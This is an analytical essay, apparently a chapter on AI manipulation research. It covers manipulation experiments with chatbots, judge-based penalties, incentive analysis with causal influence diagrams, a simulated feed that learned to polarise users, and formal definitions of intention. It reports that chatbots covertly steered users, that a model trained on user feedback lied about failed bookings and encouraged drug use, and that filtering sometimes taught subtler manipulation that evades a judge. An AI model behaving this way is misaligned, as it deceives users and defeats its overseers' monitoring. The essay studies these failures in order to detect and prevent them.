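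This result complicates attempts to detect manipulation through regret. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot promoted them regardless of whether they suited the reader. On Klenk's account, that indifference is what makes influence manipulative. Yet most of this influence would pass the endorsement test, presumably because a randomly chosen book is often a good one.

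People can also object to what a system did and still want the result. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI help. Readers saw writers who used AI as more opinionated and more privileged. Writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. A survey only about the result would have missed their objections.

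*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from disclosure during the conversation. In its experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful view, such as favouring high-risk investments. For about half of them, an interface began tagging manipulative replies after the third reply, and users could open a tag to see the manipulative phrase, the technique and the hidden aim. On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the tags and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction.

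These experiments suggest another measure, the fraction of an influence's effect that remains after disclosure. About a fifth of the bad advice's effect remained when replies were tagged as manipulative. In the book experiment, the labelled chatbot kept about 86% of the unlabelled one's effect above chance. This difference may mean that the bad advice depended on going unrecognised and the book recommendations did not, but a tag that calls a reply manipulative would probably make people discount honest advice too. Smith and colleagues did not put the same tags on an honest chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from people recognising the manipulation and how much from general distrust.

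### Counting manipulative techniques

Surveys and disclosures are too slow to score every output, so researchers look for manipulation in the text. The most thorough attempt is Google DeepMind's March 2026 evaluation, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). The paper defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it subverts the person's reasoning, but it does further harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for them.

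They therefore measured propensity and efficacy separately. *Propensity* is how often the model uses manipulative techniques. They counted eight: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. *Efficacy* is how often people change their beliefs or act in the way the model promotes.

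The nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India and covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. They then had chances to act on that opinion, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. One group learned by reading cards that favoured one side. The other two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. In the "explicit" version, the model was instructed to use the manipulative techniques. In the "non-explicit" version, it had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

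The table gives the odds that a belief changed, relative to the odds for people who read the cards, so 1 means no difference. A belief "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint to the model's side, and "strengthened" if someone already neutral or on that side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Explicit | Non-explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy belief flipped | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Policy belief strengthened | 1.46 | 1.39 |
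| Finance belief flipped | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Finance belief strengthened | 4.76 | 3.53 |
| Health belief flipped | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Health belief strengthened | 1.04 | 0.73 |

Of the people whose policy view opposed the non-explicit model's goal, 46% switched to the position it promoted, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. Effects on behaviour were smaller. The largest was in finance, where the odds of investing a bonus rose by a factor of 1.52 in the explicit version. Results from India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a measure calibrated in one country may not work in another.

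The most important result is that technique and effect were only loosely connected. Akbulut and colleagues counted techniques only in the policy studies, where the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies in the explicit version and 8.8% in the non-explicit one. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any measure of belief or behaviour. In exploratory correlations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning an out-group was associated with more.

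The efficacy figures include every change of mind, even those produced by good arguments. They also compare a conversation with a set of cards, so some of the effect may come from being able to ask questions. Because no version of the model argued openly for its side, the study cannot show how much manipulation adds to honest persuasion.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap with other detectors. For their dataset, PUPPET, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In some versions the chatbot had a hidden aim, either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user dependent on it. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then scored every conversation with prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion. Of the nine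 resulting scores, eight had almost no correlation with how far beliefs had moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly. Across four models, predictions correlated with actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. But the typical error was 20 to 22 points, and the changes themselves had a standard deviation of about 22, so always guessing the average would have done nearly as well. Most of the models were also biased. GPT-4o's predictions slightly underestimated how much people moved, and Llama 3.1's slightly overestimated it.

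On most of the philosophical accounts, a clumsy appeal to guilt is manipulative even when nobody falls for it, so a loose connection between detected techniques and belief change is roughly what one would expect even if the detectors work. But neither measure gives engineers what they need, because a count of techniques is a poor guide to harm, and penalising predicted belief change would penalise a news recommender for informing its readers.

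### The judge as a penalty

Suppose engineers accept the count of techniques anyway. They would train a model, usually called a judge, on labelled examples until it could give any output a score J between 0 and 1 for how manipulative it looks. The reward for each step would then become

r − λJ

where r is the engagement reward and λ sets how many clicks a given amount of apparent manipulation costs.

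A feed has to score a huge number of items quickly, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, show how to make a judge fast enough. Their system lets users type requests such as "never show me angry content about U.S. politics". A large language model rates how well sample items fit sample requests, and the engineers train a faster model to imitate the ratings. The faster model represents each item and each request as a list of numbers, and it can compute the items' lists in advance. Multiplying an item's list by a request's list gives a score, which the recommender combines with its usual engagement predictions. CTRL-Rec was built for requests and tested on films, but a recommender could subtract a manipulation score in the same way. The faster model would add its own errors to those of the large one.

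Those errors matter more in training than in an audit. Suppose four posts compete for one place in a feed, with these invented numbers:

| Post | Clicks | Judge's score | Reward, λ = 5 | Reward, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurid scare story | 9 | 0.90 | 4.5 | −36 |
| Subtly misleading story | 8 | 0.10 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Accurate warning | 6 | 0.30 | 4.5 | −9 |
| Sober report | 5 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 2.5 |

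The scare story ranks first without the penalty. Adding the penalty puts the subtly misleading story first, because the judge barely detects its manipulation, and raising λ tenfold does not change this. The sober report ranks first only once λ exceeds 60, when a difference of 0.05 in the judge's score outweighs three clicks. The accurate warning, which the judge misclassifies as an appeal to fear, does not rank first at any of these settings.

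A judge's average accuracy can be misleading. Akbulut and colleagues found that their judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear cases but only 57.3% of the time on a set chosen to be difficult. They used the judge only to evaluate a model. A model trained with a penalty for outputs the judge flagged would first stop producing the clear cases and move towards outputs like those in the difficult set, or worse ones. The low accuracy on the difficult set may partly reflect confusion among the people who supplied the answers. In a small comparison, experts agreed with the judge slightly more than expected by chance, and with lay raters even less.

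To retrain the judge on the cases it misses, people first have to recognise them. In Smith and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 chatbot replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them. The team gave up on a classifier and instead had the manipulative chatbot record which technique it was about to use. This method doesn't carry over to recommenders, which have no such plan to record.

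Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide some direct evidence of what happens when a learner trains against a judge. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. It learned to encourage drug use in people who wanted encouragement, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then had language models remove problematic conversations from the training data, which works much like heavily penalizing whatever the judge catches. This helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

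The same experiments showed a problem with sampling. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two with these users, so a judge reading it could easily miss the harm. The users were simulated and the model was weak by current standards, but a stronger model should be better at identifying such users.

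A judge that measured something else would have a different loophole. For example, if the penalty fell on influence that users failed to notice, the system could avoid it by nagging them openly. Even an accurate judge would have a commercial cost. Röttger and colleagues trained reward models, which score text during training, to reduce the distortions that writers objected to, and users then accepted the AI's text less often. A platform that saw a similar drop in engagement would be tempted to lower λ.

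### From a conversation to a feed

A chatbot writes any appeal to guilt that appears in its replies, whereas a recommender usually shows posts that other people wrote. A judge that scores those posts would find manipulative authors, which is useful for moderation. But the recommender's own contribution is its selection of posts, which could manipulate someone even if none of the posts were manipulative.

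Suppose a healthy woman who worries about her heart clicks on an accurate article about heart disease. Over the next week the feed shows her forty more, all accurate and carefully written. A judge that reads them one at a time gives each a score near zero, so the total penalty is near zero too. If anything is objectionable, it is the proportion, as when Jack kept bringing up the layoffs. Similarly, no single episode is at fault when a recommender draws people into a long video series that they keep watching only because of the time they have already put in, an example Carroll and colleagues mention.

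Adding up the judgements on single items does not solve this. Smith and colleagues gave users a running summary of the whole conversation, but it counted tagged replies, so it would have shown no problems if no reply had been tagged. Some users noticed a pattern themselves. One complained that the chatbot had offered only one option and seemed to be steering her towards it. Her objection depends on what the other replies left out.

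The judge would therefore have to evaluate the whole sequence. This takes much more computation, because CTRL-Rec's shortcut is to compute each item's numbers in advance, and there are too many sequences to do the same for them. A feed that fills 20 places from 1,000 candidates has roughly 10⁶⁰ possible orderings. Training is also harder. If the judge gives the week as a whole a low rating, training has to identify which of the week's choices to change, and the first article about heart disease may have been a good one.

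It is uncertain how much such sequences influence people. In the experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues used earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The third of participants with the most openings heard 2.4 times as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not move further. The effects of small exposures may not simply add up. But the assistant had to wait for a suitable moment, while a feed chooses the subject and can return to it every day.

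A judge that could read whole sequences would still need information about the reader. A woman whose doctor has just diagnosed heart disease might want all forty articles and be grateful for them. Her feed and clicks could be identical to the other woman's, so a judge given only those would have to score both women the same.

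## Manipulation as an incentive to change the user

An auditor who cannot tell the two readers of heart articles apart could instead ask whether training rewards the recommender for making people more anxious about their hearts. The answer doesn't depend on which woman is reading, and the auditor can look for this incentive before anyone has seen a post.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour, in this sense, when that behaviour would raise the reward it receives in training. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot, who has an incentive to move to a safe altitude. Predicting that a competent pilot will do so doesn't require knowing how her mind works, and the same is true of an autopilot. It does require some facts about the surroundings, since a safe altitude for an aeroplane may not be safe for a helicopter.

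To analyse a recommender this way, the auditor needs to know its training objective, horizon and available actions, and must make some assumptions about how posts affect people. She doesn't need the trained model, which platforms rarely release, or a view on whether software has intentions. The approach also fits some ordinary ideas about manipulation. Jones stood to gain by shoving his rival off the train, and some definitions of manipulation between people require that the manipulator benefit.

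The objective alone doesn't account for all manipulation, though. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a language model whose objective rewards only imitating internet text can still pick up manipulative behavior from that text. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommenders, the extra pressure to change users also came from outside the objective, in this case from the outer selection process.

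### Drawing the recommender

The usual tool for finding incentives is a causal influence diagram, a graph of the decisions a system faces. Squares are decision nodes, the choices the system makes. Diamonds are utility nodes, the quantities that training maximises. Circles are structure nodes, all other relevant variables. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it chooses.

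Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well in a test. Her decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, but the causal diagram has no arrow from her decision to illness, because putting a lecture online doesn't affect whether students are ill.

Kasirzadeh and Evans draw their recommender in two stages, the first of which includes only the parts of the Markov decision process. If each time step is a day, the system begins day 1 with a record of the user's behaviour, S₁, and chooses some posts, A₁. The posts and the old record affect the new record, S₂, and the reward R₁ comes from comparing the two records. The same process repeats on day 2.

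This diagram leaves out the user. Alice and Bob had identical records, yet Alice was more likely to open the article on federal politics, so something outside the record must affect what goes into it next. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a node θ for the interests that a user's behaviour has not revealed, which is roughly the user state. An arrow runs from θ₁ to S₂ because interests affect clicks. Another runs from A₁ to θ₂ because what people read can change their interests, and including it doesn't require a theory of how that happens.

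The finished diagram has two important routes from today's posts to a reward:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₁. The system shows the user something she already likes, and she clicks on it.
- A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂. The system changes what she likes, which affects what she clicks on tomorrow.

Designers want the system to use the route through S₂. The route through θ₂ is the concern, and changing the engagement measure does not remove it. For example, Kasirzadeh and Evans show that rewarding the time people spend reading an article adds nodes to the diagram but leaves the θ₂ route in place.

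### The test for an incentive

Under an earlier definition, a system had an incentive over any variable if it would benefit from being able to set that variable at will. A chess program would then always have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. Carey and colleagues' definition also requires that the system's decision be able to affect the variable. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls this kind of incentive an *instrumental control incentive*.

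Let U be the total reward and X the variable in question, such as the user state. Let X_d be the value that X would have had if the system had made some other decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation c that the system could face and some alternative d such that

E[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E[U | c]

The right-hand side is the expected reward from the system's actual decision. The left-hand side is the expected reward from the same decision if X alone took the value it would have had under d. Any difference between them must come from the decision's effect on X.

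The definition covers one decision at a time, so in the three-day example we fix the choices on days two and three as outrage and consider only day one. If the recommender shows outrage on day one, the user becomes hooked, and the total is 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 clicks. If it still shows outrage on day one but she starts day two balanced, as the mixed feed would have left her, outrage earns 3 clicks on day two and hooks her, then earns 9 on day three, for a total of 3 + 3 + 9 = 15. The other six clicks come from the recommender's effect on her state, so it has an incentive to influence that state. With a one-day horizon, the reward is settled before her state changes, so the two totals are equal.

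Under the definition, an instrumental control incentive exists whenever the two sides differ, regardless of which is larger. Suppose a site does best by showing adverts that slightly annoy its users, because the income outweighs the visits it loses later. The site would do even better if the adverts caused no annoyance, so the two sides differ. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive over annoyance, although it gains nothing by annoying anyone.

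Carey and colleagues also proved that a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. Checking for such a path requires no numbers. Without one, the decision cannot affect the reward by way of X, so resetting X to its value under a different decision never changes the expected reward. To show that any such path is enough, they suppose that the decision is either 0 or 1 and that each later variable on the path copies the one before. The reward then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1, and resetting X to its value under 0 would reduce the reward from 1 to 0.

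The diagram permits the incentive but does not prove it exists, because an arrow shows only that one variable can affect another. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a diagram can establish that a system lacks a given instrumental goal, but never that it has one. For a recommender with a horizon of two days or more, the diagram cannot rule out the incentive because of the path through θ₂. With a horizon of one day, the objective does not include R₂, so the path leads to nothing that training maximises.

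### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for changing a user's opinions or preferences as a means to more engagement later. Their definitions use the concept of an instrumental goal, which requires that the system can affect a variable and that the effect raises its expected reward. The second condition adds the direction missing from the formal incentive. The site with the annoying adverts has no instrumental goal to annoy people, because annoying them does not raise its expected reward.

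User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at one or more time steps. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, for at least one possible record, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had not affected later preferences.

Learnability is a property of the training problem, so an analyst can assess it before training begins. Exploitation depends on the policy that training produces, and a recommender may not learn to tamper even when tampering is learnable. Checking for exploitation normally requires a simulator, because a platform cannot observe how people would behave if its posts did not change them.

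### Why this is not reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues treated the manipulation of social media users as a possible case of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing its task. Another of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. A capable agent could use the bug to raise its score directly. It seems natural to put recommenders in the same category, because the user's response determines whether a recommendation earns a reward.

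Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this is a mistake. A recommender's reward function is an explicit rule, such as one point per click. Hooking a user changes the probability that she clicks, which is part of the transition function, but leaves the rule unchanged. They therefore classify user tampering as "transition tampering".

This affects which remedies are available. In the kind of reward tampering used for comparison, the system cannot alter the correct reward parameters, so it tampers by distorting its own estimate of them. Three of the proposed remedies assume that the correct parameters have no effect on the states the system observes next. In a recommender, the user's hidden interests play the part of those parameters, and that assumption fails whenever the record includes clicks, because the interests affect what the user clicks. Engineers could remove from the record every sign of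 whether past recommendations succeeded, but then the system could not learn which ones work.

A fourth remedy avoids this assumption by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's initial preferences, instead of for her actual clicks. It requires a detailed model of those preferences and some way to update it when they change for reasons other than the recommendations. Without such updates, a user who became interested in politics on her own would still get hardly any political posts. Later proposals for removing the incentive face the same difficulty.

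The line between the two kinds of tampering is less sharp than these definitions suggest. If a platform trained its reward function on users' ratings, changing the users could also change the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues call it "feedback tampering" when a system influences its own training feedback. Whatever the label, the main obstacle for recommenders is that they have to learn people's interests from their behaviour, and their recommendations can change those interests.

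### A simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulated feed to test whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find such a strategy. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns one point per click and has a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks count almost as much as immediate ones. It records how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked on, but has no explicit model of her politics.

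There are five simulated users, with these initial probabilities of clicking on a post:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing or right-wing user gets a post from the opposing side, her probability of clicking on posts from her own side goes up. The simulation multiplies it by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Centrists do not respond in this way.

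Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong left user only left-wing posts would get about 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Seven right-wing posts would get only about 0.7 clicks, but they would raise her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to the maximum. The remaining 23 posts could then get about 17 clicks, for a total of roughly 18.

The recommender used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates through trial and error the total reward each action will lead to in each situation. Companies generally use versions with deep neural networks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler form because it provably converges towards the best policy. A deep network might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward, which would have left their question unanswered. Each 30-step training run used one of the five users, chosen at random. They evaluated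 the finished policy over 10,000 runs with each user.

With left-wing users, the policy spent roughly the first quarter of the run showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. No recommendations could polarise the centrist user, and the policy's recommendations to her stayed close to her initial preferences.

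The same phases appeared with users outside the training population, including an extreme left-winger who clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.5 and on other posts with probability 0.05. Retraining several times also led to much the same policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans were more troubled that a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the run and then stuck to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. They concluded that the algorithm had learned to tamper even though safer policies with similar rewards existed. But ten random posts would include about three from the opposing side, so the alternative also gained something from accidentally polarising people. Its rewards therefore don't show how much a recommender could earn without any polarisation.

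A cleaner comparison, based on the definition of exploitation, would be to switch off the polarisation, retrain the recommender and see whether its policy changes. The centrist user provides a rough version of this comparison because opposing posts had no effect on them. The contrast with the other users is therefore good evidence that the algorithm was responding to the polarising effect.

The simulation provides much less evidence about real feeds. Its designers built in the polarising effect, and the simulated users cannot close the app after a run of irritating posts. It does show that a learner can find and use such an effect when one exists, even without being given the information that users have opinions.

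### Applying the definitions to the outrage feed

Tampering is learnable for the three-day recommender because hooking the user raises total clicks from 15 to 21. The recommender also exploits tampering, because training would lead to the mixed feed if outrage could not hook anyone. A balanced user would then always give 5 clicks to the mixed feed and 3 to the outrage feed.

Changing the discount factor can change what the recommender does without removing the path through the user state in the diagram. With γ at 0.3, three days of outrage are worth 3 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 6.51 and three days of the mixed feed are worth 5 + 1.5 + 0.45 = 6.95. The extra clicks on later days no longer make up for the clicks lost on the first day of outrage, so training leads to the mixed feed.

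With a one-day horizon, tampering is not learnable, but the definition of exploitation has an awkward result. Suppose the one-day recommender hooked the user yesterday while trying things out, so it shows her outrage again today. In a world without influence, the same record would describe a balanced user, and the same training would have led to the mixed feed. The two policies differ for this record, so the recommender counts as exploiting user tampering, although it never had anything to gain by hooking her.

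But the comparison also picks up recommenders that only adapt to changes in their users. If a cooking video gets someone interested in baking and a myopic system then offers her baking videos, the system's policy may depend on the first video's influence without the system having any incentive to cause it. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe learnability as necessary for tampering, so requiring both definitions to hold is probably closest to what they meant.

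The criterion gives the same verdicts whether the outrage content is accurate reporting on a scandal or misleading clips, because only the clicks and the user state matter. But it avoids one problem with Klenk's account, which classifies both the mixed feed and the recipe site as manipulative because they rank by predicted clicks. Under the incentive criterion, they are not manipulative if they optimize only one step ahead, since they then have no incentive to change what their users will like later.

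### Incentives without influence, and influence without incentives

A system with an incentive to change its users may never act on it. Carroll and colleagues list possible reasons, including too little data, too little training and a learning process that gets stuck on a mediocre policy. The incentive may also be negligible if the system has little power over people. A critic could fairly say that a recommender has not manipulated its users if it never changes them, whatever its training rewarded. One response is to require an intention to influence people, which would pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives.

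A recommender can also harm users without any incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues note that even a system with random initial settings could, with very low probability, behave in a highly manipulative way. A more realistic case is the one-day recommender, which keeps showing outrage to a user who is already hooked on it.

The formal definition deliberately excludes side-effects. Even if every optimal policy changed users' beliefs in the same way, there would be no instrumental control incentive over those beliefs unless the change affected the reward. Carey defines a separate "impact incentive" that covers both side-effects and influence that serves the reward. An auditor concerned with users' welfare would need that concept too, because a feed that makes people miserable as a side-effect is not much better for them than one that does so to increase its reward.

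Effects that raise the reward still deserve special attention. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, compare some human states to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random. Training with an incentive to change such a state amounts to a search for the right places. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly robust to unintended influence because most people can think critically and hear from many sides. If moods or beliefs shift easily with whatever is in the feed, the absence of an incentive gives much less protection.

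### Which variables to draw

An auditor's conclusion also depends on which variables she includes in the diagram. Kasirzadeh and Evans's first diagram had no node for the user's interests, so no path ran through them. A company that submitted this diagram to a regulator would appear to have no incentive to change users' interests. The proof that a missing path rules out an incentive holds only if the diagram includes every relevant arrow.

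Adding detail to the diagram can also make an incentive appear. The one-day recommender seems to have no incentive to influence its user because the diagram treats showing a post and getting a click as a single step. But a headline may make someone angry, and the anger may make her click. If the auditor adds a node for this momentary anger, a path runs through it to today's reward, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that such one-step incentives are partly responsible for the spread of angry posts and clickbait. At this level of detail, though, every recommender has an incentive to influence some mental state of the user, because nobody clicks on a post without noticing it and becoming at least slightly curious.

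Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe a further problem with variables left implicit in a diagram. In their example, a system chooses the first opponent for a new player in a mobile game to get the player to spend money. It can match him with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon, so that he blames his defeat on not having one. The obvious diagram has a path from the choice of opponent through the player's ranking of the weapons to his spending. It also has a direct arrow from the opponent to spending, which covers every other effect of the match, including what he learns about playing the game.

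Suppose the system can match a player with an opponent who has a plain longsword or one who has a flashy sword that costs more but works exactly the same way. The player learns the same skills from either match. If he spends more after seeing the flashy sword, it must be because he now ranks it higher, and the system has an incentive to influence his ranking.

If the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace, watching the mace in use raises maces in the player's ranking of weapons and also starts to teach him how to fight with one. To apply the test, the auditor has to know how much the player would spend if he had learned about maces but still ranked them no higher than swords. The system's data include no such player, because in this example the two changes always happen together. A model in which the change in ranking causes the extra spending would fit all the data, and so would a model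 in which the gain in skill causes it, but only the first implies an incentive to change his ranking.

This problem is probably common in feeds. A month of posts about immigration may change what someone believes about it and how closely she follows the news, and both affect what she clicks on. If a platform says that it profits only from her greater interest, its click data may not be enough to disprove the claim. Carroll and colleagues add that the boundary between a person's preferences and beliefs is unclear, and that an AI system may represent people in categories that don't match either.

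### The teacher's incentive

The lecturer meets every formal criterion for having an incentive to change her students. A path runs from her decision through attendance to their test results, and she makes the decision because of its effect on them. The system that picks maths exercises has the same kind of incentive over its students' knowledge. Carroll and colleagues describe the approach of Kasirzadeh and Evans as a conservative one that classes all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. As a definition of manipulation, this approach would therefore wrongly include the lecturer's influence on her students, which is one of the clearest cases of legitimate influence.

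The same incentive exists when the influence is harmless. A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's essay imagines a site that suggests five posts in a row to a visitor, who either clicks on each post or leaves. She clicks on each post about cats with a probability of 50%. She clicks on a first post about pandas with a probability of only 40%, but if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she is certain to click on the remaining four. Five cat posts get an average of 0.97 clicks, and five panda posts get 2. Like the outrage feed, the site does better by starting with the less popular post because that post changes her preferences, though hardly anyone would object to a fondness for pandas.

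A defender can accept all this and limit the criterion to certain parts of the user state. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "delicate state" for anything that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, and give political beliefs as a possible example. An incentive to change a delicate state would be objectionable, but an incentive to change someone's skill at maths would not. Someone then has to decide which parts of the user state count as delicate. Political beliefs are an easy choice, but a news recommender that helps people understand an election will change those too.

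## Manipulation as intended influence

An auditor who has found an incentive to hook users knows what training would reward, but not whether the recommender showed a particular user outrage-provoking content in order to hook them or hooked them by accident. Ordinary moral judgement treats these cases very differently. Jones does wrong if he deliberately shoves his rival on the subway to make him miss an interview, but not if the train lurches and throws Jones against him, even though the rival misses the interview either way.

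The law often makes the same distinction. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the example of homicide, where killing with direct intent is murder and killing through recklessness is generally manslaughter. Some acts are offences only because of the intention behind them. Traders may cancel their orders, but they commit spoofing if they place orders they already intend to cancel in order to mislead the market about supply or demand. Legal systems differ on when they require intention. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the US but not in the UK.

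Under an intention criterion, a recommender manipulates a user only if it changes her in order to achieve some further result. Applying this to software requires a definition of intention that doesn't depend on having a human mind. Ashton thinks such a definition is possible, and points to companies, which can already commit crimes, and to crows, which bend wire into hooks to reach food.

### Would the action still have been worthwhile?

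*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention by what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to the outcome. Someone who waters her plants intends them to grow if she wouldn't water plants that were going to grow anyway. The definition assumes that the agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where a recommender's utility is its reward.

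In the three-day example, the recommender shows outrage every day and gets 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 clicks. If the user were going to be hooked from day two whatever she saw on day one, the recommender would do better to show her the mixed feed on day one, while she is still balanced, and outrage afterwards, for 5 + 9 + 9 = 23 clicks. It therefore shows outrage on day one in order to hook her, giving up two clicks that day.

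The same calculation excludes side effects. Suppose hooked users also sleep badly, but sleep does not affect clicks. Three days of outrage would still be the best plan if this user were going to sleep badly anyway, so the recommender did not intend her to lose sleep.

The calculation also handles a case that the exploitation test got wrong. The one-day recommender shows outrage to a user who is already hooked because it gets 9 clicks instead of 2. It would make the same choice today if she were guaranteed to still be hooked tomorrow, so it does not intend to keep her hooked. Similarly, the myopic system did not intend to interest anyone in baking when it showed the cooking video.

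Formally, let O be one or more variables, such as whether the user is hooked on day two. An agent that does a intends to affect O if there is a set of variables O′, containing O, such that

E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′ with O′ fixed as it would be under a)]

and no smaller part of O′ would satisfy the inequality. The maximum is over a "reference set" of alternative actions a′. In the example, the left-hand side is 21 and the right-hand side is 23.

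The definition fixes a set of variables because an agent may have several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. He wants them both dead, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Under a test that fixed one death at a time, he would count as intending neither. Fixing both removes his reason for planting the bomb. If he wants only Rufus dead, fixing Rufus's death is enough, and Sibella's death is left out because the set must be as small as possible.

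That requirement has an odd consequence when one desired result leads to another. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job, and either would be worth the effort. According to the definition, she intends to get the grades but not the job, because guaranteeing the grades guarantees the job too. The outrage feed has the same structure. Fixing the user as hooked on day two changes the best plan, since she then stays hooked. Fixing her as hooked only on day three does not, because the best alternative then gets 5 + 5 + 9 = 19 clicks, fewer than 21. So the recommender intends her to be hooked on day two but does not intend her to be hooked on day three, even though nine of the clicks come that day. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid the problem in the student's case by adding a variable to the model. An auditor of this feed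 could more simply treat "hooked from day two on" as one outcome.

### The choice of alternatives

The choice of reference set can reverse the verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the natural comparison is often with a default action, such as doing nothing. Suppose the auditor takes the default to be showing the mixed feed every day. Even if the user were guaranteed to be hooked from day two, this plan would get only 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 clicks, far fewer than 21, so the auditor would find no intention to hook her. But a hooked user is valuable only to a recommender that goes on to show her outrage, so the auditor has to include the plan that starts with the mixed feed and then switches to outrage.

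She could avoid this mistake by comparing the recommender's plan with every other available plan, but that comparison gives the wrong answer in an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. A philanthropist who cares equally about schools and clinics chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. If the five schools would be supported anyway, he would switch to the other programme for its extra clinic, so by this test he intends to support only the schools. Comparing his choice with doing nothing implies that he intends to support both, which is surely right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model, and that judgements of intention depend on it.

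A company could exploit this to pass the test by proposing the mixed feed, which sounds responsible, as the default. For a recommender, I think it is better to include every plan the system could have learned. This will sometimes miss one of several intended results, but that matters less than missing the only one.

### Foreseen side effects

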